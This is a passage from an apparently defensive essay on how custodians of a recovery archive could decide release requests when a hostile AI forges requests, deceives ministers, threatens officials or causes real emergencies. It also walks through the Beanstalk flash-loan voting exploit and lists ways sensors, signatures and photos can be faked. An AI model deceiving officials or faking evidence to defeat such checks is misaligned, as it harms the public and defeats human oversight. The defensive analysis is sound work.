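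Criminals don't need such technology if the threat is frightening enough. In September 2026 the FBI warned about scammers who posed as police and federal agents and threatened people with arrest unless they paid, as Markovic (2026) reported in *Scammers impersonate cops, use arrest threats to extort victims*. An impostor might threaten custodians in a similar way by telling them that refusing is a crime.

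### The Beanstalk theft

Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project on the Ethereum blockchain, let depositors vote on changes. Ordinary proposals had to complete a full voting period, but a function called emergencyCommit let urgent ones take effect sooner so that the project could fix faults quickly. Stephens explains in *Flash loan governance vulnerability* that the function mainly required a proposal to be at least 24 hours old and to have the support of two-thirds of the voting power.

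On 16 April 2022 an attacker deposited enough to submit two proposals to Beanstalk. One would donate $250,000 to a Ukrainian relief fund, which drew attention away from the other. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the community could not read what the second proposal would do, because it pointed to a program the attacker had not yet published. People therefore could not inspect that program during Beanstalk's one-day waiting period.

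When the 24 hours had passed, the attacker took out a flash loan of more than a billion dollars. Such a loan needs no collateral because the whole transaction is cancelled if the borrower doesn't repay the loan within it. In that single transaction, the attacker deposited the money, gained about 79 per cent of the voting power, passed the proposal, took the project's assets and repaid the loan. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by the developers, Beanstalk Farms, put the theft of users' assets at about $77 million. Estimates of the total loss, which also count Beanstalk's own tokens, are around $182 million.

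The software worked as written. Its developers had assumed that nobody could gather two-thirds of the votes without broad support, so they had it count whatever votes existed at that moment. Under the ordinary procedure, voting closed before a proposal took effect, so votes borrowed at the last minute would not have counted.

The attacker did not have to manufacture an emergency, because emergencyCommit never checked for one. It required a large majority instead, so the attacker only had to imitate one. Boards often write similar exceptions. If an archive opens early when five ministries agree that the situation is desperate, the AI needs only their agreement, whether or not anything desperate has happened.

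### Would better procedures have stopped these attacks?

Many of these victims had weak procedures. 404 Media reports that Verizon gave a woman's address and phone logs to an alleged stalker who had posed as a police officer while writing from ProtonMail, an ordinary private email service. He then drove, armed with a knife, to where he thought she lived. The Paypers reports that Beanstalk's project leads admitted their vote count had no protection against flash loans. Criminals with thousands of possible targets find the careless ones, so these cases don't show that an AI could imitate every trigger. An archive whose custodians expected a hostile AI would surely do better than these victims did.

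Better procedures have limits too. 404 Media's *Hackers Target Company That Vets Police Data Requests for Tech Giants* reports that hackers went after police accounts on Kodex when companies began to rely on it to vet requests. Dataminr's *Illicit Sale of US Police Department Accounts and Kodex Global Access* describes a February 2026 offer to sell Kodex access together with police email credentials and forged identity documents. The offer doesn't prove that a forged request got through, but it means an archive would have to protect whoever vouched for its requesters as carefully as the archive itself.

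Stronger identity checks also wouldn't help against a deliberately caused emergency, because the hospital asking for help is genuine. That case supports the fourth premise more strongly than any of the frauds, since it doesn't depend on anyone's carelessness. The premise seems sound for exceptions triggered by reports, documents, credentials an attacker can steal, or suffering the AI can cause. Most emergency exceptions rely on triggers like these. But the premise covers every possible trigger, and none of this evidence rules out a check that resists forgery.

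Until a board has such a check, it could have custodians work faster in an emergency while still requiring the same evidence for release. After a report of dying patients, for example, the board might bring in a night shift and send two people to the hospital. The AI could still exhaust the custodians with false alarms, so the board would have to limit how many urgent inquiries they took on at once. A real hospital might then have to wait behind invented emergencies.

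## Who has the right to ask

An archive's rules can settle who may ask for release, but someone entitled to ask may still be mistaken, frightened or selfish. Custodians therefore need to check four things, since a request can pass any three of these tests and fail the other: whether the requester is who they claim to be, whether the rules entitle them to ask, whether they are acting freely and on true information, and whether the need exists.

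| Test | A request that fails only this test |
|---|---|
| Identity | A deputy minister who may ask in her own name signs as the minister, hoping for a quicker answer |
| Entitlement | A surgeon truthfully reports that her hospital's computers are dead, but only the health ministry may ask |
| Freedom and true information | A hospital director really needs clean software, but accomplices of the AI have threatened her family and want to see what she receives |
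| Need | A minister who knows all the facts wants chip designs so that a company in his district can profit from them later |

The deputy minister can sign again, and the surgeon can go to the ministry if anyone there still answers. Under the definitions used so far, turning the surgeon away is not a wrongful refusal, because the rules don't entitle her to ask, but her patients suffer just as much as if it were. A board could therefore keep wrongful refusals off its record simply by allowing very few people to ask.

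### A minister deceived by the AI

Suppose the health minister comes to the archive in person. The custodians have known her for years, her papers are in order, and the rules name her as someone who may ask. Nobody has threatened her. She believes that responders have removed the AI and that hospitals in three cities are ready to reinstall their software. Both beliefs come from reports that the AI altered before they reached her office.

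The requester is sincere, so watching her for signs of lying won't help, and even perfect authentication proves only that the request is hers.

In the running example, 20 requests are genuine and 80 are forged. Suppose 76 of the forged requests come from impostors and the other four from real officials whom the AI has deceived. A perfect identity check stops all 76 impostors and leaves 24 properly identified requesters. The odds that any one of them should get the contents are 20 to 4, or 5 to 1, but custodians need odds above 20 to 1 to approve a request. If they approved all 24, the four wrongful releases would do 20 units of harm each, or 80 in total. Refusing everyone would do 20.

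Just one deceived official among 21 requesters would lower the odds to exactly 20 to 1, the point at which release and refusal do equal harm. As identity checks improve, an AI has more reason to deceive ministers instead of forging their requests.

### Major Hering's question

Nuclear forces have long checked who gave an order without checking whether the order makes sense. In 1973 Harold Hering, a US Air Force major, was training to launch missiles. As Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017) explains, two officers each decode a launch order, compare the results and turn their keys at the same moment, so neither can launch alone. Hering was satisfied with those checks, but his training covered no check on the president, who gives the order.

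After class, Hering asked his instructor how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president", as Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane?* words the question. The instructor told him to put it in writing. He wrote that he would turn his key if ordered, but with a conflict of conscience, because he would be placing blind faith in one man's judgement.

Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) puts Harold Hering's question as "Who authenticates the authenticator?" The Air Force took him out of training about six days before graduation and told him that he had no need to know. According to Slate, he appealed for two years, lost his career and became a truck driver.

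Custodians who may check only identity and entitlement are in the same position as a missile crew verifying a launch order. They can be certain that a minister sent the request and had the right to send it, without knowing whether she has been told the truth.

The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks discussions of a "crazy president" make the problem look too easy. In *NC3 Decision Making* (2019), he points out that mental illness can be subtle and methodical, and that a sane leader may also make a terrible decision under pressure or on the advice of belligerent aides. The health minister is calm and well briefed but still wrong, so custodians who could refuse only obviously deranged requests would give her the archive.

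Many people assume that somebody in the chain of command would refuse a mad order. Wellerstein asks why, then, nobody writes the power to refuse into the rules. Slate repeats a report that James Schlesinger, President Nixon's defence secretary, improvised a safeguard by telling commanders to check any unusual presidential order with him first.

At a 2017 Senate hearing, Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, said he would have told a president "I'm not ready to proceed" if nobody had properly vetted a nuclear strike order. He admitted he did not know what would have happened next, according to The Hill's *Retired general says officers can refuse nuclear strike order, but process murky* (2017). PBS's *Ex-general says nuclear launch order can be refused* (2017) shows that he was talking about illegal orders, but a lawful order can still rest on false information. The Arms Control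 Association's *Senate Examines Launch Authority* reports that the witnesses thought the system already had layers of safeguards and urged caution about changing it.

Wellerstein lists serious arguments against letting others judge an order: the need for speed, the risk that an enemy will eliminate someone whose agreement is required, and the principle that civilians should control the military. Speed matters less for an archive than for a missile force. The argument about civilian control carries over better, because nobody elected the custodians, and they would be overruling a minister on how her country should recover.

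Letting custodians judge also makes them open to persuasion again. An AI that wanted the archive to stay shut could try to convince them that an honest minister had been deceived. The minister would find this very hard to disprove, because a deceived minister would deny it just as sincerely.

A narrower power seems easier to defend. Custodians could ask the minister how she knows what she has told them, but not whether her policy is wise. For example, they could ask who told her that the AI was gone, and whether that person saw the evidence or read about it. If she could not answer, they could send her back to find out. They would still have to decide which answers are good enough, but they would be judging the sources of her information, which she may never have examined herself.

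### When officials blame different enemies

Officials may also be wrong about who attacked them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, which was run four times over two months from spring 2025. The 50 participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security. They were 17 current or former US government officials, seven of whom had held very senior posts, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

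Each two-hour exercise opened with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks were under way around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. After the participants discussed what to recommend, the scenario moved forward a week, and they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through the world's digital systems, and had begun taking over factories.

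Before they had that answer, the participants' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted a forceful response to deter Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They recognised that these plans were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

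Two such plans could both reach the custodians of an archive, although the exercise was not about archives. Suppose the defence minister blames China for the attack. He asks for clean software for the armed forces and insists that no copy leave the country. The foreign minister blames the AI and wants the same software sent to Chinese network operators, since an AI that survives in China can come back. Both ministers are sincere, are who they say they are and are entitled to ask, but at most one is right about the enemy. An AI could influence which minister prevails by planting evidence about the attack, without mentioning the archive.

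Custodians are badly placed to settle that disagreement. They might instead borrow an idea from the participants, who looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. Clean software for a water plant that its operators have disconnected from every network would be useful in all three cases, whereas software for a military command preparing to confront China would be useful only if China was guilty. However, this approach favours modest requests, and defeating the AI might require an ambitious one.

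The organisers also eventually told the participants who the attacker was, an advantage that custodians may lack. In every run, the participants wanted backups to restore critical infrastructure. In one run, some pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the telephone and data network, so officials could not rely on ordinary communications. The people asking for the archive might therefore be agreeing on their request over lines that the AI controls.

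### When nobody with authority can ask

The people named in the rules may be dead or out of reach when the archive is needed. The usual remedy is a line of succession, in which the next person on a list takes over. A longer list makes it more likely that someone can ask, but also gives the AI more people to deceive.

Suppose that after an attack each official has a 50 per cent chance of being able to ask, and that the AI has deceived 5 per cent of officials. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that each official's fate is independent of the others'.

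| Officials on the list | Chance that at least one can ask | Chance that the AI has deceived at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 5 | 97% | 23% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% |

The last column matters if the AI can cut off anyone it likes, because it can then work down the list until it reaches someone it has deceived. Going from five names to ten adds only about 3 percentage points to the chance that somebody can ask, but it raises the chance that the list includes someone the AI has deceived from 23 to 40 per cent. Officials who read the same altered reports would tend to be deceived together. A long list would then add less risk than the table suggests, but a second official's confirmation would also be a weaker check.

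The AI might be able to create a vacancy without killing anyone, just by blocking a minister's calls. A board could require someone to look for her in person before a successor takes over. It could also limit successors to the archive's less dangerous contents until someone confirms that the vacancy is real.

A fallback proposed for American nuclear weapons could backfire if applied to an archive. As Wellerstein describes the proposal, the president would need the consent of the next two people in the line of succession, but could act alone if nobody could reach them in reasonable time. He suggests that this fallback might discourage an enemy from eliminating one of those two people, since the president could still retaliate. That enemy wants to prevent a launch, but a hostile AI may want the archive opened. If one minister can act alone when her colleagues are unreachable, an AI that has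 deceived her has a strong reason to cut them off.

Another approach is to issue instructions in advance that later orders cannot change. Norway did this after the German invasion of April 1940. The invaders had planned to capture the government and force the King to appoint a new one under Vidkun Quisling, a Norwegian sympathiser. The King escaped, but Quisling announced on the radio that he had taken power and ordered mobilisation to stop. According to a Norwegian diplomatic cable quoted in *Treason Denied*, a newspaper report from May 1940, telegraph stations had also sent false reports in the government's name. One general's troops repeatedly received word that the government had ordered them to surrender.

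In 1949 the Norwegian government issued a standing directive, which military offices kept on their walls throughout the Cold War. Officers were to treat any order to cancel mobilisation as false, even if it came in the King's name. If an enemy captured the King or the government, officers were to keep fighting whatever their captured leaders told them. The directive covered coercion as well as forgery, because officers were to disregard such orders even if the King had really given them.

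Sweden gives similar advice to its whole population in the brochure *In case of crisis or war*, which says that Sweden will never surrender and that any suggestion otherwise is false. It is the fifth such brochure since 1943, according to the Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency's *Download or order the brochure In case of crisis or war*. A forged announcement of surrender is less likely to work when everyone has read the instruction beforehand.

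Instructions like these are useful when one answer is nearly always right. Norway's planners were willing to have officers disobey a genuine order to stop because they thought stopping would almost always be a mistake. An archive's board could announce that any order to skip the checks is false, whoever gives it, but it could not treat every request for release as false without abandoning the hospitals.

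Advance instructions help less when two governments each claim to be the real one, as in Norway in 1940. Custodians who choose between them help decide who governs the country. If they wait for both to agree, the illegitimate government gets a veto, and so does an AI that has deceived either side. Custodians might be able to keep supplying hospitals that both governments want to reopen, but neither government is likely to accept the other's army as a recipient.

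### Ownership in the Svalbard seed vault

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault avoids most of these difficulties by leaving the decision to whoever deposited the material. The vault, inside a mountain in Arctic Norway, stores duplicate seeds from collections around the world. The Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Deposit Agreement* (2021) leaves ownership with the depositor, who can withdraw any or all of the boxes at any time, without giving a reason, by sending written notice that lists them. The ministry has a year to return the boxes, and may hand them only to the depositor, its legal successor or someone the depositor chooses. The United Nations food agency, FAO, calls this a "black box" arrangement.

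The Syrian civil war led to the first withdrawal. The fighting damaged a seed collection near Aleppo belonging to ICARDA, an international centre for farming research in dry regions. Reuters' *Syrian war spurs first withdrawal from doomsday seed vault* reported in September 2015 that researchers had asked for seeds to replace it. ICARDA was moving its seed work to Lebanon and Morocco. It took back another 52,451 samples in 2017, according to the Crop Trust's *More Than 50,000 Seeds Withdrawn From Seed Vault*. By September 2019 it had withdrawn everything it had deposited, which ICARDA counted as 116,476 samples.

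The Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished* notes that no other genebank had yet needed to withdraw seeds. ICARDA had begun replacing what it took and had deposited new seeds of 42,729 samples, most of them grown from the withdrawn seeds.

Under the contract, the ministry only had to establish that the notice came from ICARDA and that the boxes belonged to ICARDA. It did not have to assess the damage in Aleppo or decide whether Lebanon was a safe place for the seeds. A mistake would also have done limited harm. The contract normally requires depositors to keep another duplicate in a suitable genebank and to deposit only seeds that are available to other people, so a thief would have gained little.

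Parts of a recovery archive could work the same way. A hospital or power company could deposit a sealed box with its own settings, firmware and backup keys, and custodians would return the box to its owner without asking why. An AI that deceived one hospital would get only that hospital's box, and would have to start again with the next. However, the ministry's one-year limit would be far too slow, and an owner could still be tricked into withdrawing its only clean copy while the AI was waiting for it.

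Ownership works less well for things everyone needs, such as compilers, operating systems and chip designs. If a thousand hospitals each own a copy of the same compiler, the AI can study it by deceiving just one of them. If a single company owns the only copy, everyone else depends on a firm that may no longer exist. The Svalbard contract provides for a depositor's successor and sends unresolved disputes to international arbitration, but patients could not wait for arbitrators to decide who had inherited a chip design. People who never deposited anything, perhaps because they were too poor or their hospital is too new, would have no right to ask.

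A mixed archive might therefore return private boxes to their owners and keep the shared contents under stricter rules. Someone would still have to ask for those contents on everyone's behalf, and the AI could deceive that person as easily as it deceived the health minister.

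## Proof of need that does not rest on argument

A minister who has been deceived will defend her request as sincerely as one who hasn't, so custodians would learn more by going to the hospital and trying to switch on its computers than by listening to her. If they ignored every plea but acted on what they found there, they would be unpersuadable without being rigid, like Ulysses's crew with their sounding line. This would also be the hardest test of the fourth premise, that an AI can imitate whatever would trigger an exception.

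For an archive's purposes, something is evidence if it is much harder to produce when the claim is false than when it is true. Its likelihood ratio is then well above 1, and stays there after the AI learns that custodians rely on it. If an AI could write forty pages of failure logs as easily as a hospital could, the logs are just an argument, even though they take the form of records.

Custodians can still use arguments to find evidence. If a caller says that the servers in the hospital's basement are dead too, custodians can go and check, and after that it doesn't matter who called or how convincing the call was. But they have to decide in advance which findings will count as proof of need. Otherwise the AI can argue about what the evidence means without having to tamper with it.

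### What an AI would have to control

| Evidence | What the AI would have to control to fake it | What custodians still don't know if it is authentic |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | The sensor, its connection to the archive, or the thing it measures | Why the reading changed |
| Signed document | The signing key, the signer, or the reports the signer relied on | Whether the signer is right |
| Photograph | An image generator | What lies outside the frame |
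| Messenger known to the custodian | The messenger, or what the messenger saw and heard | Anything the messenger did not see |
| Visit to the failed site | The site, or the visitors' directions, instruments or report | Who caused the failure and who would gain from release |

People have already fooled sensors without tampering with the data in transit. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) mentions carmakers' defeat devices, software that made emissions controls work properly during official tests and less well at other times. It also mentions the artist Simon Weckert, who made Google Maps show a traffic jam by walking a cart full of mobile phones along a Berlin street. The phones really were moving slowly, but there was no traffic. Encrypting the data would not have exposed either trick.

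A digital signature proves only that someone used a key. An AI that controls the computer on which the minister signs can use her key, and one that has altered her briefings can mislead her into signing. Photographs are even weaker evidence, because the AI can make one without controlling anything at the hospital. Custodians could ask for a picture with a freshly chosen word written on the ward's wall, but an image generator can add the word in seconds.

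Meeting a messenger in person rules out an imitated voice. Custodians should ask what she saw herself, because anything she was only told is no better evidence than a letter. The AI could still threaten her, or arrange for her to see a few dead machines and not the working ones.

A visit is the hardest of the five to fake. To make visitors find a hundred dead computers, the AI has to disable a hundred computers, mislead the visitors about their location, or corrupt their testing equipment. Visitors can guard against the last two by carrying a paper map and their own instruments. They cannot guard against a real emergency that the AI has caused, so the fourth premise still holds in that case, but the AI now has to attack a hospital each time it makes such a request.

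### How many checks a release needs

Suppose 95 per cent of genuine requests and 5 per cent of forged ones pass a check. Passing it has a likelihood ratio of 95 ÷ 5, or 19. In the running example, a wrongful release is 20 times as bad as a wrongful refusal and one request in five is genuine, so release needs a ratio above 80 and one check is not enough. Passing a second check, equally good and independent of the first, raises the ratio to 19 × 19, or 361, which justifies release. But only 90.25 per cent of genuine requests pass both checks, so custodians refuse the other 9.75 per cent.

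If the AI then sends so many forgeries that only one request in a hundred is genuine, the ratio must exceed 1,980. Custodians then need three checks, which give a ratio of 6,859 but refuse 14.3 per cent of genuine requests. The table shows the total harm for 20 genuine requests, before and after the AI sends the forgeries.

| Checks a request must pass | Likelihood ratio | Genuine requests refused | Cost with 80 forgeries | Cost with 1,980 forgeries |
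|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 5% | 81 | 1,981 |
| 2 | 361 | 9.75% | 6.0 | 101 |
| 3 | 6,859 | 14.3% | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 130,321 | 18.5% | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Refuse everyone | – | 100% | 20 | 20 |

Two checks are enough to justify release before the flood, but a third is still worth having because it prevents more harm than it causes. The earlier strict rule turned away half of all genuine requesters and yielded a ratio of only 50.

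Custodians could also approve requests that fail one check out of four. Failing a check divides the ratio by 19, so a request that passes the other three has a ratio of 361, which is enough before the flood. Under this rule, custodians would refuse only 1.4 per cent of genuine requests and approve about one forgery in 2,000, for a total loss of about 1. After the flood, 361 is too low, and custodians would have to require all four passes.

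All these figures assume that the checks are independent, which is easy to get wrong. If forgers who beat the first check also beat the second half the time, the ratio for passing both is only about 36. Two checks are independent only if the AI has to take control of different things to beat them. A sensor reading and a signed letter are close to being one check if both pass through the hospital's mail server.

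Emergencies that the AI has really caused are the worst case. The 5 per cent of forgeries that pass a site visit might all come from hospitals that the AI has disabled, and these would pass every later visit too. The next check has to examine something else, such as the equipment that will read the archive's contents.

Failures by honest requesters can go together too, since a badly damaged hospital may fail several checks at once.

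### When custodians cannot check everything

Each check takes people and time, so custodians may have to choose which claims to check. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) works out the best rule for a listener who can check only one of two facts, when the speaker knows both and wants the listener to agree whatever the facts are.

In Glazer and Rubinstein's first example, each of two facts is a number between 0 and 1, all combinations are equally likely, and the request deserves approval if the numbers add up to at least 1. A listener who ignores the speaker can check the first number and approve if it is at least a half, but she will be wrong a quarter of the time. If she instead lets the speaker choose which number to show her and approves only if it is at least two-thirds, she will be wrong one time in six. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can do better.

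For an archive, the two numbers could be how badly a hospital's computers have failed and how much the archive's software would help. Custodians would let the hospital choose which one to demonstrate, but would set a higher threshold because anyone given that choice would pick the stronger one. What the hospital says would affect only which number the custodians check.

Some mistakes are unavoidable under any such rule. Suppose one hospital qualifies because both its patient records and its laboratory are down, and two others don't qualify because one has lost only its records and the other only its laboratory. If custodians will approve the first hospital after one check, at least one of the others has some chance of being approved by claiming that both are down. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the probabilities of a mistake in the three cases always add up to at least 1.

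Custodians can make fewer errors by choosing at random what to inspect. Suppose there are three systems, every combination of working and failed systems is equally likely, and a request is justified if at least two have failed. The best rule that doesn't use chance is wrong 25% of the time. If the hospital names two systems that it says have failed and custodians toss a coin to decide which one to inspect, they are wrong 18.75% of the time.

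In models with a finite number of possible cases, speakers can respond to the best rule in a way that is best for them and leaves the listener no reason to depart from it. Custodians following such a rule would not face the gap Larry Alexander describes between what a rule requires and what they have reason to do.

However, Glazer and Rubinstein assume that nobody can fake the fact being checked. A hostile AI would show custodians whichever fact it had faked, so letting requesters choose could be the worst policy. Choosing by coin toss is safer, but an AI that had faked one of the two systems would still succeed half the time, and it could apply again under another name.

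Custodians could also save effort by checking only the larger requests. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) starts from the kind of spending cap that Amador and colleagues studied, then lets the government request an audit, which costs money and reveals the true size of the government's need.

If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a cap with an escape clause. The government spends as it likes up to the cap. If its need is far enough above the cap, it can ask for an audit and then spend exactly what the need justifies. If its need is only slightly above, it must stay within the cap, because the benefit of spending more would not cover the cost of the audit. Auditing every case is never best, however cheap audits are. The escape clause also restrains governments that never use it, because they cannot get a large sum by exaggerating their need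 if large sums require an audit.

When audits are more expensive, it can be better to audit only middling needs and let governments with the greatest needs take, unchecked, a sum so large that a government with a middling need would rather be audited than spend it. An archive should not copy this, because a hostile AI may always want more. For an agent like that, Halac and Yared find that the cap with an escape clause is the best way to use audits, whatever they cost, and that everyone who goes unaudited gets the same amount. The equivalent for an archive would be to give one fixed package to anyone custodians have not checked, and to require an inspection before releasing anything more.

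They also describe how Germany tightened the escape clause in its fiscal rules. Until 2010 the government could exceed its fiscal limits when there was a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". The newer clause covers natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control, and parliament must approve its use along with a plan for reducing the accumulated deviation. Requiring that an emergency be outside the hospital's control would similarly stop a hospital from wrecking its own machines to qualify for release, but it would not exclude a hospital whose machines the AI had wrecked.

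The model assumes that audits always find the truth and that the auditor can punish a liar as severely as necessary. Both assumptions fail badly against an enemy AI, which might corrupt the inspection and would lose little if caught. Halac and Yared expect that sufficiently inaccurate audits would amount to burning money. The AI could also ask for a thousand inspections. Charging for them might discourage it, but a ruined hospital may be less able to pay than the AI.

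### When the AI can fake the check

If requesters can fake a test with some effort, custodians can sometimes make it reliable again by asking for more than they need to see. Perez-Richet and Skreta show how this works in a model where faking gets harder the further it departs from the truth.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a hospital deserves clean software if at least 40 per cent of its computers are dead, and that each 10 points by which it exaggerates the damage cancel a quarter of what it gains from release. Custodians should then set the pass mark at 80 per cent. A hospital with exactly 40 per cent would break even by exaggerating enough to pass, and one with less damage would lose more than it gained. All the deserving hospitals therefore pass and all the others fail, although the deserving ones with less than 80 per cent have to cheat. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive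 falsification and show that the best test in their model depends on it.

If faking is easy enough, no pass mark completely separates deserving requesters from undeserving ones. The best test then gives some undeserving requesters a chance of approval without faking, so that they have less reason to fake a top score. When faking is very easy, custodians must also refuse some deserving requesters. When it takes no effort, they should decide as if they had never run the test.

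In the model, everyone values approval equally and needs the same effort to tell the same lie. A hostile AI might want the archive far more than any hospital does and forge logs with almost no effort, so a pass mark high enough to deter it would exclude the hospitals. Approving some bad requests to discourage faking makes sense only if a bad approval does limited harm, which is not true of an archive's most dangerous contents.

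The results on detecting fakes are more useful to an archive. Detection adds most when faking takes few resources. If faking takes none, a test is informative only if custodians can tell when someone has tampered with it. An archive's board might therefore do better to buy seals that show when someone has opened a sensor than to buy more sensors.

Custodians could also simply rely less on anything that is easy to fake. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, explain why this can improve decisions even when the data still contain useful information. In their model, a decision-maker sees a number *x* and wants her decision to match a true quality *η*. She chooses a weight *β* that sets how strongly the decision responds to *x*, and people inflate the number accordingly:

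*x* = *η* + *mβγ*

Here *m* is how easy the number is to inflate, and *γ* is how able or eager a particular person is to inflate it. A larger *β* gives people more reason to inflate *x*, which makes *x* a worse guide to *η*.

In one example, the right weight to put on the data would be 1 if nobody manipulated it. A decision-maker who keeps adjusting her weight as people respond will settle at about 0.68, but she would do better to commit to about 0.59. The formula gives an average squared error of 1 if she either ignores the data or naively uses the full weight, about 0.32 at a weight of 0.68, and about 0.29 at 0.59. Most of the improvement therefore comes from allowing for manipulation at all, and commitment adds a little more.

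The commitment can be worth much more in some cases where the people with the lowest *η* are the best at inflating *x*. A hostile AI fits this description because it has no genuine need and is very good at forgery. As the data become easier to manipulate, the best weight to give them falls towards zero.

But the rule is hard to keep. Once the decision-maker has settled on a weight of 0.59, people inflate less, and the data she receives would justify a weight of 0.74. Custodians in her place would see fairly good evidence that they were required to discount, so Larry Alexander's gap would return. The board would have to forbid them from giving the evidence the weight it seemed to deserve.

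Frankel and Kartik also assume that people lie less when they gain less from lying, but an AI with no better use for its effort might inflate every number as far as it could, however little weight custodians gave those numbers. They treat the decision as a matter of degree, like setting a credit limit, whereas the archive's most dangerous contents are either released or withheld. Their model also doesn't cover an AI that makes a real emergency look minor because it wants custodians to refuse.

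Their advice about which data to trust is less affected by these differences. They suggest that a credit score should rely more on the length of a borrower's credit history than on current use of credit if the history is harder to manipulate. An archive could similarly compare a hospital's claims with equipment lists and power records that the hospital deposited years earlier, before an AI had any reason to alter them. In a related result, Cetemen and Dilmé (2026) find in *Dynamic Test Design* that the need to deter cheating limits how intensively an employer can test a worker on probation. An AI has most reason to fake a single decisive check, so several modest ones may be safer.

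### Forms, short messages and no conversation

Even custodians who rely on physical checks have to receive requests, and an open-ended conversation gives an AI room to argue. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, restricting the speed and length of the AI's responses made it less persuasive, but it still matched the coached debaters. A board that wants to remove persuasion altogether has to go further and leave custodians no decision that an argument could change.

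A fixed form can let an AI request recovery without arguing for it. Ten yes-or-no questions allow only 1,024 different requests, few enough for the board to decide in advance how custodians should respond to each. The AI can still lie on the form, so every answer should be something custodians will check. A box for "other relevant circumstances" would let the AI argue its case again.

Without that box, some hospitals cannot explain what is wrong. Suppose every computer in a hospital works, but altered firmware is making its drug pumps give the wrong doses. If the form asks how many machines have stopped, the truthful answer is none, and custodians refuse the request. *The Limits of Verifiability*, a paper on communication with evidence, calls this a trade-off between credibility and flexibility. Tying claims to evidence makes them easier to believe but restricts what people can say when their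 evidence doesn't reflect everything they know. The paper finds that verification improves communication when the two sides' interests are far enough apart and hinders it when they are close enough. Custodians share hospitals' interests but not an AI's, and they have to use the same form for both.

A possible compromise is to let the requester send a short message that names a place and something to measure there, but gives no reasons. For example, a hospital might write "ward 3, measure what the pumps deliver". An inspector then takes a measuring cylinder to the ward and finds that the doses are wrong. The message has changed what custodians look at without lowering the standard of evidence they require.

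The rule does not mention wrong doses, so someone still has to decide whether they justify release. Custodians could send the measurement to the board, which can add a line to the form. The AI might then try to persuade the board, but it would have to argue against a measurement anyone could repeat. It could also fill the space with false leads to keep inspectors busy, so each requester should get only a few inspections.

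Banning conversation also makes ordinary mistakes harder to correct. If an administrator ticks the wrong box, a custodian who notices that the answers are inconsistent cannot ask about them, and the administrator cannot explain. The custodian could return the form with the inconsistent answers marked, which would let the administrator correct them without opening a discussion.

### Emergency vaccine stockpiles

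People can decide quickly when the evidence is standard, as the international emergency vaccine stockpiles illustrate. A country with an outbreak applies to the International Coordinating Group (ICG), which has four member agencies. According to WHO, the group considers the state of the outbreak, the country's vaccination plan, its existing vaccine stock and what remains in the stockpile. The secretariat should circulate a request within one day of receiving and reviewing it, and the members should decide by consensus within two working days of having all the information they need. If they approve the request, the vaccine should arrive within seven days.

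The group generally meets its targets for circulating and deciding requests, but the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Reform of the International Coordinating Group for Vaccine Provision* (2019) reports that the vaccine arrived within seven days for only 18 per cent of the requests approved in 2016–2018. Licensing and customs clearance in the receiving countries were a major cause of delay, and the people deciding the requests had no control over either.

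When cholera broke out in Borno, Nigeria, in August 2017, the vaccine took 32 days to arrive, and almost none of that time was spent approving the request. According to *The reactive vaccination campaign against cholera emergency in camps*, Nigeria had licensed the vaccine only weeks before, after a workshop on cholera preparedness. It sent its first request 20 days after the outbreak and got immediate approval. About 915,000 doses reached the capital ten days later and Borno within another two days. The request for second doses took nine days to approve, and the vaccine arrived a month after that.

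Many campaigns were slower. *Global oral cholera vaccine use, 2013–2018* found a median delay of three months between an emergency and the first round of vaccination. Poor laboratories and governments' reluctance to report cholera added to the delay by holding up confirmation of some outbreaks. *Uganda's cholera elimination journey in a cholera endemic region of Africa* reports that vaccination in Hoima district could not begin until the outbreak was over. In Bududa district, health workers used doses left in the country from an earlier campaign, started quickly and seem to have shortened the outbreak.

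An archive could fail in the same way if its board measured only how long the custodians take. The ICG's two-day target applies once the information is complete, so the time a country spends completing its application doesn't count. *Rapid cholera outbreak control following catastrophic landslides and floods*, a study of the Bududa outbreak, describes the back-and-forth over requests as often time-consuming. An archive's board should measure from the hospital's first request. It could also do the equivalent of licensing the vaccine early, by registering hospitals and testing the archive's software on their equipment before anything goes wrong.

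The comparison is less helpful on forgery. Governments have been reluctant to report cholera even when they had it, so the ICG has had less reason to worry about invented outbreaks, and a shipment sent by mistake wastes vaccine but doesn't arm anyone. An archive that faced a hostile AI would need more checks than the ICG does, and they would take longer. Leftover local copies of the archive's software would also be riskier than leftover doses like those in Bududa, because each is another copy that the AI could reach.

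## Waiting periods, vetoes and partial release

Delay held back the cholera vaccine when people were already ill, but it can also be useful, because someone may discover a forgery after custodians have believed it. Suppose custodians approve a request but wait a fixed number of days before releasing anything. In the meantime, they show the request to people who might know whether it is genuine, such as engineers near the hospital. Anyone who can show that the request is forged may veto the release.

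### How long to wait

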